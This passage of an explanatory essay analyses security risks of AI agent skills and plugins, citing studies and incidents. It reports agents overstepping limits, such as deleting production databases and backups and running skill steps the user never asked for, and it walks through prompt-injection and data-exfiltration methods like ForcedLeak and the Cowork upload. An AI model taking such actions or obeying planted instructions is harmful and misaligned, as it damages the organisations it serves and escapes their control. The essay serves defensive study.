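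An agent can also get another agent to use its permissions on the first agent's behalf. ServiceNow makes software that handles requests inside large organisations, and its AI platform is called Now Assist. In 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that attackers could exploit the way Now Assist agents find and recruit each other. In an example from TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, a malformed customer request reaches an agent with few privileges, which then gets a more privileged agent to act for it. The organisation assumes that a request from one of its own agents is legitimate.

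According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers could use this method to copy company data, change records and gain further privileges. AppOmni found that it worked even with protection features switched on. Aaron Costello, who led the research, said the behaviour was expected under certain default settings and was not a bug in the AI. AppOmni recommends supervising agents' actions and separating their duties, so that an agent handling customer requests can't easily pass tasks to one with access to sensitive records.

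AppOmni also reported a separate vulnerability to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* describes how attackers could exploit it to create accounts with full privileges through agents. The attacker would control such an account, so restricting the agent afterwards would not remove the attacker's access.

### Whether agents need broad permission

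People often use an agent because they can't specify every step of a task in advance, and tight limits can block useful actions that nobody foresaw. Hardy saw this problem at Tymshare, where each new restriction on opening files broke legitimate programs. The last version of the rule that he wrote down had 14 logical operators.

The company could limit a skill to one folder, two accounting operations and one mailbox, and its author could still write the procedure in ordinary language. Writing it that way removes the obstacles that Li and colleagues identified for plugin authors. ChatGPT's original plugins are therefore weaker evidence for broad permission than they seem, even though few people adopted that tightly restricted design and OpenAI shut it down in April 2024.

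The invoice skill can complete every step this week without its 10 extra permissions. If a disputed bill requires the agent to correct an old entry, the company could grant that permission when the employee starts the dispute. The case for broad permission is stronger for a coding agent looking for a fault in an unfamiliar system, because it might have to read almost any file to find the cause. Even so, the agent may not need permission to send data to outside addresses or change the company's payroll.

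Making agents useful therefore justifies giving them access to many permissions, but it doesn't justify giving every skill all of them for every task. Narrower permissions take more work, because somebody has to decide what each task needs and respond when the agent lacks a permission. Hardy reported that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than comparable ones built on access lists and performed very well, although he worked for a company with a capability system. He also warned that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had more disadvantages than benefits. Companies that want narrow permissions for agents face that difficulty, because most of their files and accounting systems already grant access by login.

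## How the agent chooses when to run a skill and with what input

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do with the invoice skill, but the model still decides when to use the skill and which files, dates and amounts to give it. The fourth premise of the argument from approval is that these decisions stay within what the reviewer assumed. That premise can be false even if the skill's author is honest and every laptop has the reviewed copy.

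### Choosing a skill by its description

The model picks a skill from the list of names and descriptions in its context, but space limits can cut the descriptions short. Anthropic allows each skill 1,536 characters in Claude Code's list. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex limits the whole list to about 2% of the context window. If the list is too long, Codex shortens the descriptions and may then leave out some skills, with a warning. If the invoice skill's description ends with "not for invoices from earlier years", the model might not see that restriction.

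Long skill lists also make models less likely to use the right skill. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents 82 tasks with the relevant skills installed, then added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Across three open-weight models, the share of relevant skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Even 100 irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills opened by 16 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the relevant skills with no irrelevant ones installed and 30.9% with 1,000.

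With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents opened a wrong skill in only about 7% of runs and far more often worked without any skill. Leaving a skill unopened is a safety problem if it contains precautions. For example, if SKILL.md tells the agent to check whether an invoice is already in the ledger, an agent that never opens the file may skip the check, but it still has the accounting tools. Employees might not notice, since Opus 4.6 solved almost as many tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills as with none (62.2% against 64.9%).

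When the three open-weight models had only to choose skills, not do the task too, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones from the same long list. *The Router Within* (2026) takes up this idea by proposing that the agent's own model choose a skill in a separate step, before any skill text enters its context. In a 10-task test, Liu, Chen and Zhang hid the descriptions of the irrelevant skills, and the agents again opened most of the relevant ones. An administrator can get a similar benefit by enabling only the skills a department needs.

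Claude Code and Codex let the model choose when to run a skill by default, but a skill's author can change a setting so that the skill runs only when the user asks for it by name. Anthropic recommends this setting for skills with side effects, such as releasing software, because users don't want the model to release code just because it looks ready. If the invoice skill had used it, the agent would not have run the skill on the auditors' folder by itself. But if the employee had asked for the skill by name, the model would still have picked the files.

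### From a supplier's document to a command

A skill's instructions often include a command with blanks for the model to fill in, such as a file name or a date. The model takes some of these values from the user's request and others from emails, web pages or documents. Text written by an outsider can influence every step, from when the model chooses a skill to when the skill's output returns to the context.

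| Step | With the invoice skill | Where an attacker's text can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The model decides that the task calls for the skill | An email the agent has already read can make the skill seem relevant |
| Arguments | The model fills in file names, dates and amounts | A field in an invoice can hold text that a shell would treat as a command |
| Execution | The shell starts the extraction script | The shell can run the attacker's command, or a flaw in the script can |
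| Output | The program adds the extracted text to the context | Small print in the invoice can direct the model's next tool call |

The last step matters even if the extraction script has no flaws, because the script turns a supplier's document into text for the model. A script can also print a password or key along with its normal output. The secret then stays in the context window, and a later injection could lead the model to send it out.

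Some skills fetch instructions as well as data from outside. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, which found that 17,822 referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times. The survey did not count attacks, but each of these skills lets someone outside the review change what the agent reads.

A skill can keep affecting an agent after the task is finished. In Claude Code, the text of SKILL.md stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, so the invoice instructions may still affect an unrelated request an hour later. Help Net Security reports a related warning from Noma that an administrator can see that a skill has loaded, but can only guess which of its instructions led to a particular email or deletion. Noma sells security products for agents, but the difficulty follows from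 how skills work, because the model combines their text with everything else in its context.

### Honest mistakes in 48,682 skills

Most researchers who study unsafe skills look for malicious authors or, like Schmotz and colleagues, test files they have altered themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University and Nankai University, looked for mistakes by honest authors that an outsider could exploit through an agent. Their study, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (November 2026), covers all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March. They assumed an attacker who can write an email, document or web page that the agent will read, but cannot change the skill, the user's request or the model.

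A static scan traced agent-supplied values through the skills' Python and JavaScript code and flagged 848 skills in which such a value seemed to reach a point where the computer would execute it. One researcher read the code of all 848 and confirmed an exploitable path in 315, or 0.65% of the registry. A second researcher labelled the same cases independently, and the two agreed only moderately. They disagreed mostly about whether the agent or the person who installed the skill controls certain settings. The true number is probably higher, because a search of two file types the scan had skipped found 32 more.

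In 81 flagged skills, the documented procedure creates the exposure by instructing the agent to pass content from users or outside sources to the vulnerable script. A reviewer could find these skills by reading SKILL.md alongside the code.

Outdated packages were much more common. About half the skills whose dependencies the researchers could identify, 1,555 in all, used a package version with a publicly known vulnerability. In 78.3% of these, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers could check, although more than half of the affected skills had received a new version.

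The researchers then tried to exploit 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using harmless test code and fake passwords. They succeeded with 21 of the 22 flaws in skills' own code. In the remaining case, the script checked the input and rejected it. They could not exploit any of the 14 vulnerable packages, usually because the skill never called the faulty function or the agent's input couldn't reach it. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but the researchers also read the code and found that the agent's input could reach the faulty function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). An administrator with a long list of scanner alerts should therefore start with those about the skill's own code.

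The study also found two risks that a scan of ordinary software would tend to miss. The first is risky installation steps in SKILL.md, such as downloading a program and immediately running it. An estimated 910 skills had such steps there, compared with about 40 that had them in separate installation scripts. The agent program doesn't run those scripts automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md and may carry out its steps. The second risk, printed secrets, was rarer, with 22 confirmed cases and perhaps 125 more.

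### The travel skill

One of the confirmed skills handles business travel. The agent takes city names, dates and passenger details from the user's request and puts them into commands. An attacker could send a travel-approval email with a command hidden in the destination field, which the skill's author assumed would contain a place name. If the agent copies the field unchanged, the computer runs the attacker's command with the employee's permissions. The skill stores login tokens and passengers' identity numbers on disk, so the attacker could steal both.

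One of the skill's scripts has a flaw, as it joins the values it receives into shell commands at nine points without checking them. But SKILL.md tells the agent to use other scripts, which bypass that one. When the researchers tested the skill with a live agent, the agent wrote the "destination", which contained a hidden command, into its own command line. The shell executed the hidden command while preparing to start the skill, before any of the skill's code ran, so repairing the script would not have prevented this.

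### What happened when the researchers removed the shell

To separate these routes, Li, Guo and colleagues write A(c) for the command that agent A builds from the user's request, SKILL.md and some outside content c. They count a skill as exploited if there is some c for which running A(c) executes the attacker's code. That code can run either inside the skill, because of a flaw in its scripts, or in the agent's shell before the skill starts. Whether an attack works therefore depends on the agent as well as the skill, and can't be determined from the skill's code alone.

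The researchers ran 200 of the flagged skills with a live agent. In one version of the attack, they placed the test command in a field of the outside content. In another, they added an instruction to pass the field on unchanged. The agent executed the test command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). The earlier code review had found no exploitable flaw in 56 of those 97.

They then re-ran the 97 attacks under two conditions. The agent either kept its shell or had to use a tool that starts a named program directly and passes it each value as plain text. Without a shell, a command hidden in the destination field is treated as a city name instead of being run. The skills and the container stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the shell's effect.

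| Condition | Attacks that worked again, out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Agent uses a shell | 92 |
| Agent starts the program directly | 10 |

All 10 attacks that still worked after the change used flaws that the code review had confirmed. The planted command therefore reached a flaw in the skill itself in 10 of the 200 sampled skills, or 5.0%. This is a minimum, because another 18 skills lacked a package they needed to run and the researchers did not retest them.

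An attacker can therefore exploit a skill even if its code is flawless, and a change to the agent program can remove most of the danger without anyone editing a skill. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend direct execution for the commands that skills document. An agent could keep its shell for other work, but planted instructions might then lead the model to use the shell anyway. Direct execution also doesn't stop false but well-formed values, such as a fraudster's bank account number, which is harmless as a command but still sends the payment to the wrong person.

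It also doesn't help when the skill's purpose is to run generated code. Another skill in the study sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, which writes a short program to find the chapters, and the skill then runs that program. An attacker could hide instructions in the book to get the model to add harmful code, which would run with the user's ambient authority. If the program fails, the skill requests a corrected version, giving the attacker up to three more attempts.

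### How far the results apply to current agents

The live agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the 48.5% rate does not describe current products. It also applies only to skills that the scanner had flagged, not to ClawHub as a whole. The researchers used their own test program, whereas a product such as Claude Code has permission rules and an optional sandbox that might block some of the planted commands.

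In a pilot with 18 skills, gpt-4o-mini often reworded values such as city names, which removed the planted command. It passed on web addresses and dates unchanged. An explicit instruction in the outside content could stop the model from rewording values, and in the larger test it made 21 more skills exploitable. The researchers also tried the stronger gpt-4o on five skills. It refused values that were recognisably code, even with the explicit instruction, but did not refuse values that looked like ordinary arguments.

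Current models may well refuse more of these values, but a script that executes whatever it receives stays vulnerable whichever model calls it, because the shell runs a hidden command no matter who wrote the command line. The researchers therefore recommend checking values where they enter the skill. In the invoice skill, the extraction script could accept only file names that exist in the invoice folder, so it would not depend on the model to recognise an attack.

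### Requests that misuse an honest skill

An attacker who can talk to the agent directly doesn't need to plant text in a document. *SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 100 most popular ClawHub skills, unmodified. A language model looked for weaknesses in each skill and wrote a plausible request to exploit them. If the attack failed, the model used the agent's actions to revise the request, for up to five rounds.

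The method succeeded against 9% to 26% of the skills, depending on which of 10 models ran the agent. The rate was 23% with GPT-5.4 and 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single, openly malicious request worked against only 1% to 4%. Most successes on these skills came in the third or fourth round, so a test with one hostile request would have missed them.

These rates probably overstate the harm. One model, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, judged every result, and it counted attempted operations as well as completed ones. In the researchers' example, a skill for posting job listings had an access key written into its code. The attack was meant to make the agent read the key and send it to an outside address. The judge recorded a success once the agent had tried to open the folder and the key had appeared, without evidence that the key had left the machine.

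The attacker must also be able to write the user's request. An employee who already has full access to the accounts gains little by tricking an agent into using them. The danger is greater when the agent has more access than the person asking, as when the junior employee's requests run through a powerful service account.

A skill can also make an agent more likely to help with a harmful request. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five small models harmful requests with and without well-meant skills that contained no harmful instructions. Across three benchmarks, the skills raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Skills written by experts raised it by 12.7 points. The default skills also improved accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 points.

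In one case, a user asked a simulated household robot to microwave a mobile phone. Without a skill, the agent recognised the hazard and refused. When given a skill with general instructions for household tasks, it still recognised the hazard but microwaved the phone.

Agents acted unsafely in 53.4% of runs with a skill that matched the request, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. This suggests that a relevant procedure does more than fill the context. A separate check of each tool call before it ran reduced the unsafe share by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks. Larger models may behave differently, but reviewers face the same problem because clear instructions for entering an invoice also help someone who wants to enter a false one.

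### Misapplication without an attacker

An agent that follows a skill too faithfully can take steps that the reviewer approved but the user didn't request. If an employee asks only for the total on an invoice, the agent might open the invoice skill and work through every step, including adding a ledger entry and emailing a summary.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) identified this as one of three recurring failures when agents used risky skills from public marketplaces. In the other two, the agent either missed the risk or noticed it and went ahead anyway. The benchmark pairs 263 skills with harmless requests that the agent could complete safely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the best result but still took an unsafe action in 17.1% of cases. It warned the user about the risk in 78.3%, so it handled some cases safely without telling the user that the skill was risky.

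Of the 263, 139 were malicious, so the 17.1% is not an error rate for honest skills. The other 124 could be safe if the user had clearly authorised what they did, but became dangerous when the request was vague or the agent went beyond it. The researchers found these context-dependent risks especially hard for agents to avoid.

Agents have caused serious damage through their own mistakes. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. Help Net Security reports that the database held more than 1,200 records of executives and that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. Reports of such incidents describe coding agents using general tools and don't attribute the damage to a skill.

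More recent models have made comparable mistakes. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code destroyed his work at that speed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other locations. A command to clear one folder can therefore delete files stored elsewhere.

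A better-documented case occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars.

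The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent tried to fix the problem with an access token meant for a limited function, but the token gave broad rights at Railway, the company's cloud provider. One call deleted a storage volume that held both the live database and its backups, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

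When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Landymore cautions in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, which may not be accurate. A model can produce a plausible reason for an action without a reliable record of why it acted. Landymore also reports that Railway later restored the data, after PocketOS had resumed work from a three-month-old backup.

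Crane said the company had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. The model could read those rules, but nothing enforced them when it called tools. If the token had granted only the permissions needed for its purpose, Railway would have refused the deletion even though the model had guessed wrong.

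## Approved components and destinations in combination

Companies usually install more than one extension. Suppose the finance department's agents also have three others: a contracts skill that looks up the confidential prices each supplier charges, a research skill that reads whatever suppliers publish on their websites, and a messaging plugin that can write to anyone. The administrator reviewed them one at a time. The contracts skill takes in no outside text and sends nothing, the research skill handles no confidential data, and nothing in the messaging plugin would make an agent write to a stranger.

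An employee then asks the agent to compare a supplier's contract with the offers on the supplier's website and message the result to a colleague. The website contains hidden instructions to send the supplier its competitors' prices as well, and the agent follows them. All three extensions worked as the administrator expected and all three reviews were correct, but the fifth premise of the argument from approval, that approved parts stay safe together, was false.

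In symbols, let c(x) be the subset of {private data, outside text, outward channel} that extension x gives an agent. For an agent that can use a set S of extensions,

c(S) = ⋃ c(x), taken over every x in S

Each of the three extensions contributes a different element, so together they contribute all three. The danger depends on c(S), the elements that the whole set contributes, but a review of one extension can only establish c(x), the elements that extension contributes.

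Help Net Security describes a similar case, ContextCrush, from a white paper by Noma. A developer using Cursor asks for coding help, and the agent fetches documentation that an attacker has altered. Hidden instructions in the documentation lead the agent to copy the developer's local files into a GitHub discussion thread that the attacker controls, while the developer sees only ordinary coding help.

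### The context window as a channel

The contracts skill and the research skill are connected only through the context window, so a reviewer won't find any code in their files that links them. The agent program adds the web page's text to the window, and the model reads it and calls the contracts skill. The prices are then added to the same window, and the model copies them into a message.

Text can also stay in the context window after an extension has finished. If the agent uses the contracts skill to look up prices at nine o'clock, the prices may still be there when it reads a supplier's website at ten. An instruction on the website can then get the agent to send them. A permission prompt on the contracts skill wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to call the skill again.

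Passwords and access keys can enter the window in the same way. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched the sample for terms related to credentials and analysed the surrounding text and code, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, marked so that they could be traced. Each skill ran three times on a normal task and three times with hostile instructions in the outside content. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously, comparing each one's behaviour with its stated purpose.

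They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these to be malicious and attributed the other 437 to carelessness. Of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, 1,007 (73.5%) were secrets exposed in output, usually by a leftover debugging line. On a developer's own machine, such a line shows the secret only to the developer, but an agent program passes the secret to the model. One skill for Google's office software printed the tokens that give access to the user's account.

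Of the 520 skills, 394 leaked secrets through printed output. If a company picked 20 skills at random from the marketplace, the chance that at least one would print a secret is 1 − (1 − 394/17,022)²⁰, or about 37%. A company that reviews its skills should do better, but in 76.3% of the affected skills, the researchers could find the problem only by considering the instructions and code together.

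Chen and colleagues tested skills one at a time, so they didn't measure how often one extension sends out a secret that another has printed. They call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, meaning that a secret reached some output during normal use, though an outsider did not necessarily receive it. In their tests, 237 skills exposed credentials when processing hostile content but did not do so consistently in normal runs. An administrator who tests such a skill on ordinary tasks could easily approve it. The sample came from a single marketplace, so rates elsewhere may differ.

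The researchers recommend that agent programs remove anything that looks like a credential from a script's output before the model sees it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes a stronger protection, which is to keep credentials out of the sandbox entirely so that nobody can extract them from it. This works for a password that other software can use on the agent's behalf, but not for contract prices, which the agent has to read to do its job.

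### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent the combination that got past the three reviews: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an external channel that could carry data out.

An agent can send stolen data out by routes other than email. When a program loads an image from a website, it sends the site a request, and the image's address can contain stolen data. A link that the user clicks can carry data too. A single tool may also provide all the capabilities needed for the theft. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues written by strangers, open private code and propose changes that exposed it.

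The invoice skill has the same problem because it reads suppliers' documents, has access to the ledger and uses an email tool that accepts any address. An administrator who checked it against Willison's list would find the danger without considering any other extension. The skill would pass if the email tool were restricted to the finance mailbox. Enabling the messaging plugin in the same session would bring the danger back, even though nobody had changed the invoice skill.

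Vendors fixed most of the cases Willison collected by closing the route through which data could leave. They can do this in products they design but not in a set of tools that a user has assembled, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. He doesn't accept attack-detection software as a substitute, because its sellers often claim to catch about 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

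Companies that follow this advice strictly have to give up some useful work. In *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?*, Bowley thinks people don't yet appreciate how much the advice restricts agents. His examples of private data and untrusted input include invoices and supplier documents, which the finance department wants its agent to handle. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic argues for accepting some of the risk because better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, even though agents with more access could do more damage. It also thinks the downside of not using capable agents has grown enough to favour adoption, provided developers can make the products safe.

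The trifecta is too permissive in another respect. It describes data theft, so it allows an agent to read suppliers' invoices and change the ledger as long as no data can leave the company. A fraudulent invoice could still lead the agent to make a false entry.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends Willison's idea to actions that change something inside the company. It is a rule for developers to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

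| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | A: untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | B: sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | External communication | C: changing state or communicating externally |
| What the rule excludes | All three together | All three in one session without supervision |

A new session starts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires that a person approve the agent's actions or that another reliable check validate them.

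Restricting the invoice skill's email tool to the finance mailbox would satisfy Willison's rule but not Meta's, because adding a ledger entry changes state. The company could try to remove property A by accepting invoices only from suppliers it trusts, but a criminal might have taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox. It could remove B by running the skill on a copy of the accounts with invented data, but the real bills would remain unprocessed. Or it could restrict C by having the agent prepare entries for an employee to confirm. This would probably be the most practical option, although employees would still do some of the work the company wanted the agent to do.

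Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session. For example, it can browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. With the contracts skill, the agent could read the supplier's website and then look up the prices, but the employee would have to send the message.

Willison reviewed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), two days after Meta published it. He soon added an objection, which he repeated in an online discussion of the piece. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe", but he pointed out that this pair can do harm without private data. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can edit the company's website might publish a false notice. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism, and Meta changed the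 diagram. The author described the rule as a minimum requirement for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection, not as sufficient security.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, welcomes the hard boundary but asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. The answer matters because an empty context window doesn't erase everything an agent has saved. If a hostile web page makes the agent add a note to its long-term memory, the next session may load the note along with private data. The two sessions would each satisfy the rule if they were considered separately.

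The rule may also be too strict for some products. Meta expects it to fit badly with background agents, where asking for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta hopes that other software can eventually supervise such agents, but for now it prefers human approval and conventional software controls.

### Reviewing 20 extensions together

Administrators usually approve extensions one by one, but these rules apply to everything an agent can do in a session. A set of n extensions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so twenty approved extensions make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Reviewing each of these 1,330 combinations for 15 minutes would take more than 330 hours, or over eight working weeks. A twenty-first extension would add another 20 pairs and 190 triples.

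Willison's and Meta's lists make the task more manageable. An administrator can check each of the 20 extensions for three properties, which takes 60 judgements, and then look at which extensions can run in the same session. Suppose five extensions only read private data, six only take in outside text, four only send messages, and the other five do none of these. There are 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 sets of three extensions that together have all three properties. The administrator can prevent all 120 combinations without reviewing each one by keeping the four messaging extensions out of sessions that use the others.

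This method depends on correct labels, and the common plugin format has no field for them. Meta suggests that tools declare which of the three properties they have, so an agent program could allow a call, block it or ask for approval. The declarations would still need checking, because a publisher might overlook that a tool can send data out by loading an image.

Noma's analysis of hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills suggests that many companies would find the full trifecta in a single component. According to Help Net Security, half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Noma also reports that a typical enterprise connects well over a hundred high-risk tools to its agents. These vendor figures measure what tools could do, not how many attacks occurred, and they depend on what Noma considers high-risk.

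Noma also identifies combinations that are dangerous even if no data is stolen. In DockerDash, an attacker published a software package with instructions hidden in its description. Docker's AI assistant inspected the package and then ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. In another example, an insider alters an agent's long-term memory so that it schedules small recurring payments. A company that checked only whether private data could leave would miss both attacks.

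### ForcedLeak

One way to break the trifecta is to stop the agent from sending data out, which companies often try to do with an allowlist of destinations. In 2025, Noma found a flaw called ForcedLeak that bypassed such a list in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records.

Companies can put a Salesforce form on their website, and Salesforce stores each potential customer's submission as a record called a lead. An attacker could enter instructions in the form and wait for an employee to ask Agentforce to process the lead. The agent would then collect other customer data and include it in the address of an image on an outside server. When the image loaded, the server would receive the data. The attacker would need access only to the public form, since an employee's routine request to a legitimate agent would trigger the attack.

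Salesforce had a list of domains that its pages were allowed to contact, but one of them had expired and was for sale. According to BeyondMachines, the researchers bought it for $5. Salesforce Ben reports that Noma believes the data theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the list. The list's maintainers had assumed the domain could still be trusted, so it stayed approved after its owner lost control of it. The same can happen with software approved by name.

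Noma, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), also blamed the language model for failing to distinguish legitimate data from malicious instructions. Each weakness would have been less serious alone, because data could leave by this route only if the agent followed the malicious instructions and Salesforce had let the domain expire.

According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July, and the details became public on 25 September. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain. On 8 September, Salesforce also began enforcing an allowlist called Trusted URLs, which prevents its agents from sending output to addresses not on the list.

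In August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) had already announced another protection, which would require human confirmation for Agentforce actions such as updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order or resetting a password. The advisories present this as a defence against prompt injection and don't mention ForcedLeak. Confirmation can stop an agent from changing a record, but the attack Noma demonstrated only needed to read records and load an image.

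The new allowlist also gives customers more to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need or risk disrupting the service. Someone also has to keep checking who owns those domains, because enforcing the list doesn't show whether a domain on it should still be trusted.

### Claude Cowork

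An attacker can use a permitted site to get data out even if the site's owner never changes. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor demonstrated this with Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects the agent to a folder of confidential property documents. The user uploads a document found online that looks like a skill and asks the agent to use it to analyse the folder.

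Hidden instructions in the document led the agent to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval. The attacker could then open the file and ask Claude about its contents, which included financial figures and partial social security numbers.

Cowork ran the agent's code in a virtual machine that blocked most internet addresses. It had to allow Anthropic's API, which also accepts file uploads. The destination check confirmed that an upload was going to Anthropic but not whose account would receive it, so files could be sent to any Anthropic account.

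PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test with Opus 4.5, a malicious integration guide led the agent to upload customer records by the same route. PromptArmor sells monitoring for AI products and so has an interest in publicising such flaws, but Anthropic confirms the basic problem in its own account. PromptArmor also reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger found the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it.

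According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic later changed the design so that a proxy inside the virtual machine accepts only the access token issued for that machine's session. An upload that uses an attacker's key therefore fails, even though the site is still on the allowlist. The lesson, as InfoQ summarises it, is that allowing a domain gives an agent access to every function it can reach through that domain.

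The same problem can arise with any site that accepts data from the public. In ContextCrush, the stolen files went to GitHub, a site that many software companies could not easily block. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs as its example of a site to trust. The guide covers a newer product that hides web addresses by default. The customer wants access to its own documents, but the entry names the whole site, where an attacker can also open an account. The guide doesn't report a leak by this route, and the risk depends on whether an attacker can also make the agent send data there.

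A safer rule would specify the account and the permitted function as well as the site. Anthropic could enforce the account restriction because it runs both Cowork and the service that receives the files. A company that allows GitHub or Google Docs doesn't control those services, so it would need a proxy that recognises which account each request uses, or a narrower tool that can write only to the company's own projects and folders.

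## What a person's consent covers, and automation that asks no one

The sixth premise of the argument from approval is that if a planted instruction gets past the review, the permission limits and the list of destinations, a person or a rule will still stop the resulting action. The person is usually the employee, who sees a permission prompt and clicks yes or no. Vendors now let software make much of that decision, and when an agent runs as part of an automated job, there may be nobody to ask.

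### What a click permits

Suppose Claude Code asks an employee whether it may run the invoice skill's extraction script on one file. She sees the names of the script and the file and assumes she is letting the agent read one invoice. Once she agrees, the operating system lets the script open any file she can, unless the company has turned on the sandbox.

Let V be the actions she can see in the prompt, W the actions she understands that she is allowing, and P the actions the system then permits. Her consent covers what happens only if every action in P is also in W. The consent gap is the set of actions in P that are not in W:

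P ∖ W

Careless reading widens the gap, because W may then leave out actions that V includes. If P goes beyond V, even a careful reader can't close the gap.

| The employee's answer | What she sees | What else the answer permits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to one run of the script | The script and one invoice | Anything the script does while it runs |
| Yes, and don't ask again | The same | Every later call that fits the saved rule |
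| Yes to trusting the project folder | The folder | Settings and hooks that colleagues add to it later |

### Cato Networks' ransomware test

The security company Cato Networks carried out the ransomware demonstration of December 2025, in which P went far beyond V, and called the problem a "consent gap". *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes how the company's researcher altered a skill that Anthropic had published for creating GIF animations, so that it fetched more code from the internet while it ran. In a test environment, after a user approved the skill, it fetched MedusaLocker, a working ransomware program, which encrypted the machine's files without another prompt. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude had reviewed the skill's visible code beforehand but could not see what the skill would download.

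Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that skills are meant to execute code and that users first see a warning that Claude may use a skill's instructions, code or files. The company said it was "the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills", and later gave Axios the same answer.

Cherny agrees that executing code is part of the design. Any program a person downloads can fetch more code, and she compares skills with PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool that attackers have long used to deliver malware. But Anthropic's warning gives users little help in deciding which skills to trust. They see the same warning before running the original GIF skill and Cherny's version, so reading it carefully would not add the download to W.

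Li and colleagues consider this kind of lasting trust after a single approval a structural weakness of skills. They contrast it with ChatGPT's original plugins, which users enabled for one conversation at a time. In Claude Code the weakness is narrower than they suggest, because the program still checks each tool call against its permission rules. A skill that needs five commands can cause five prompts. But the program doesn't check what a command does after it starts, which is when Cherny's download took place. More prompts for tool calls would not have exposed the download, but a sandbox that blocks unknown addresses would have stopped it without asking anyone. Cherny also recommends this kind of isolation.

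### Approvals that people reuse

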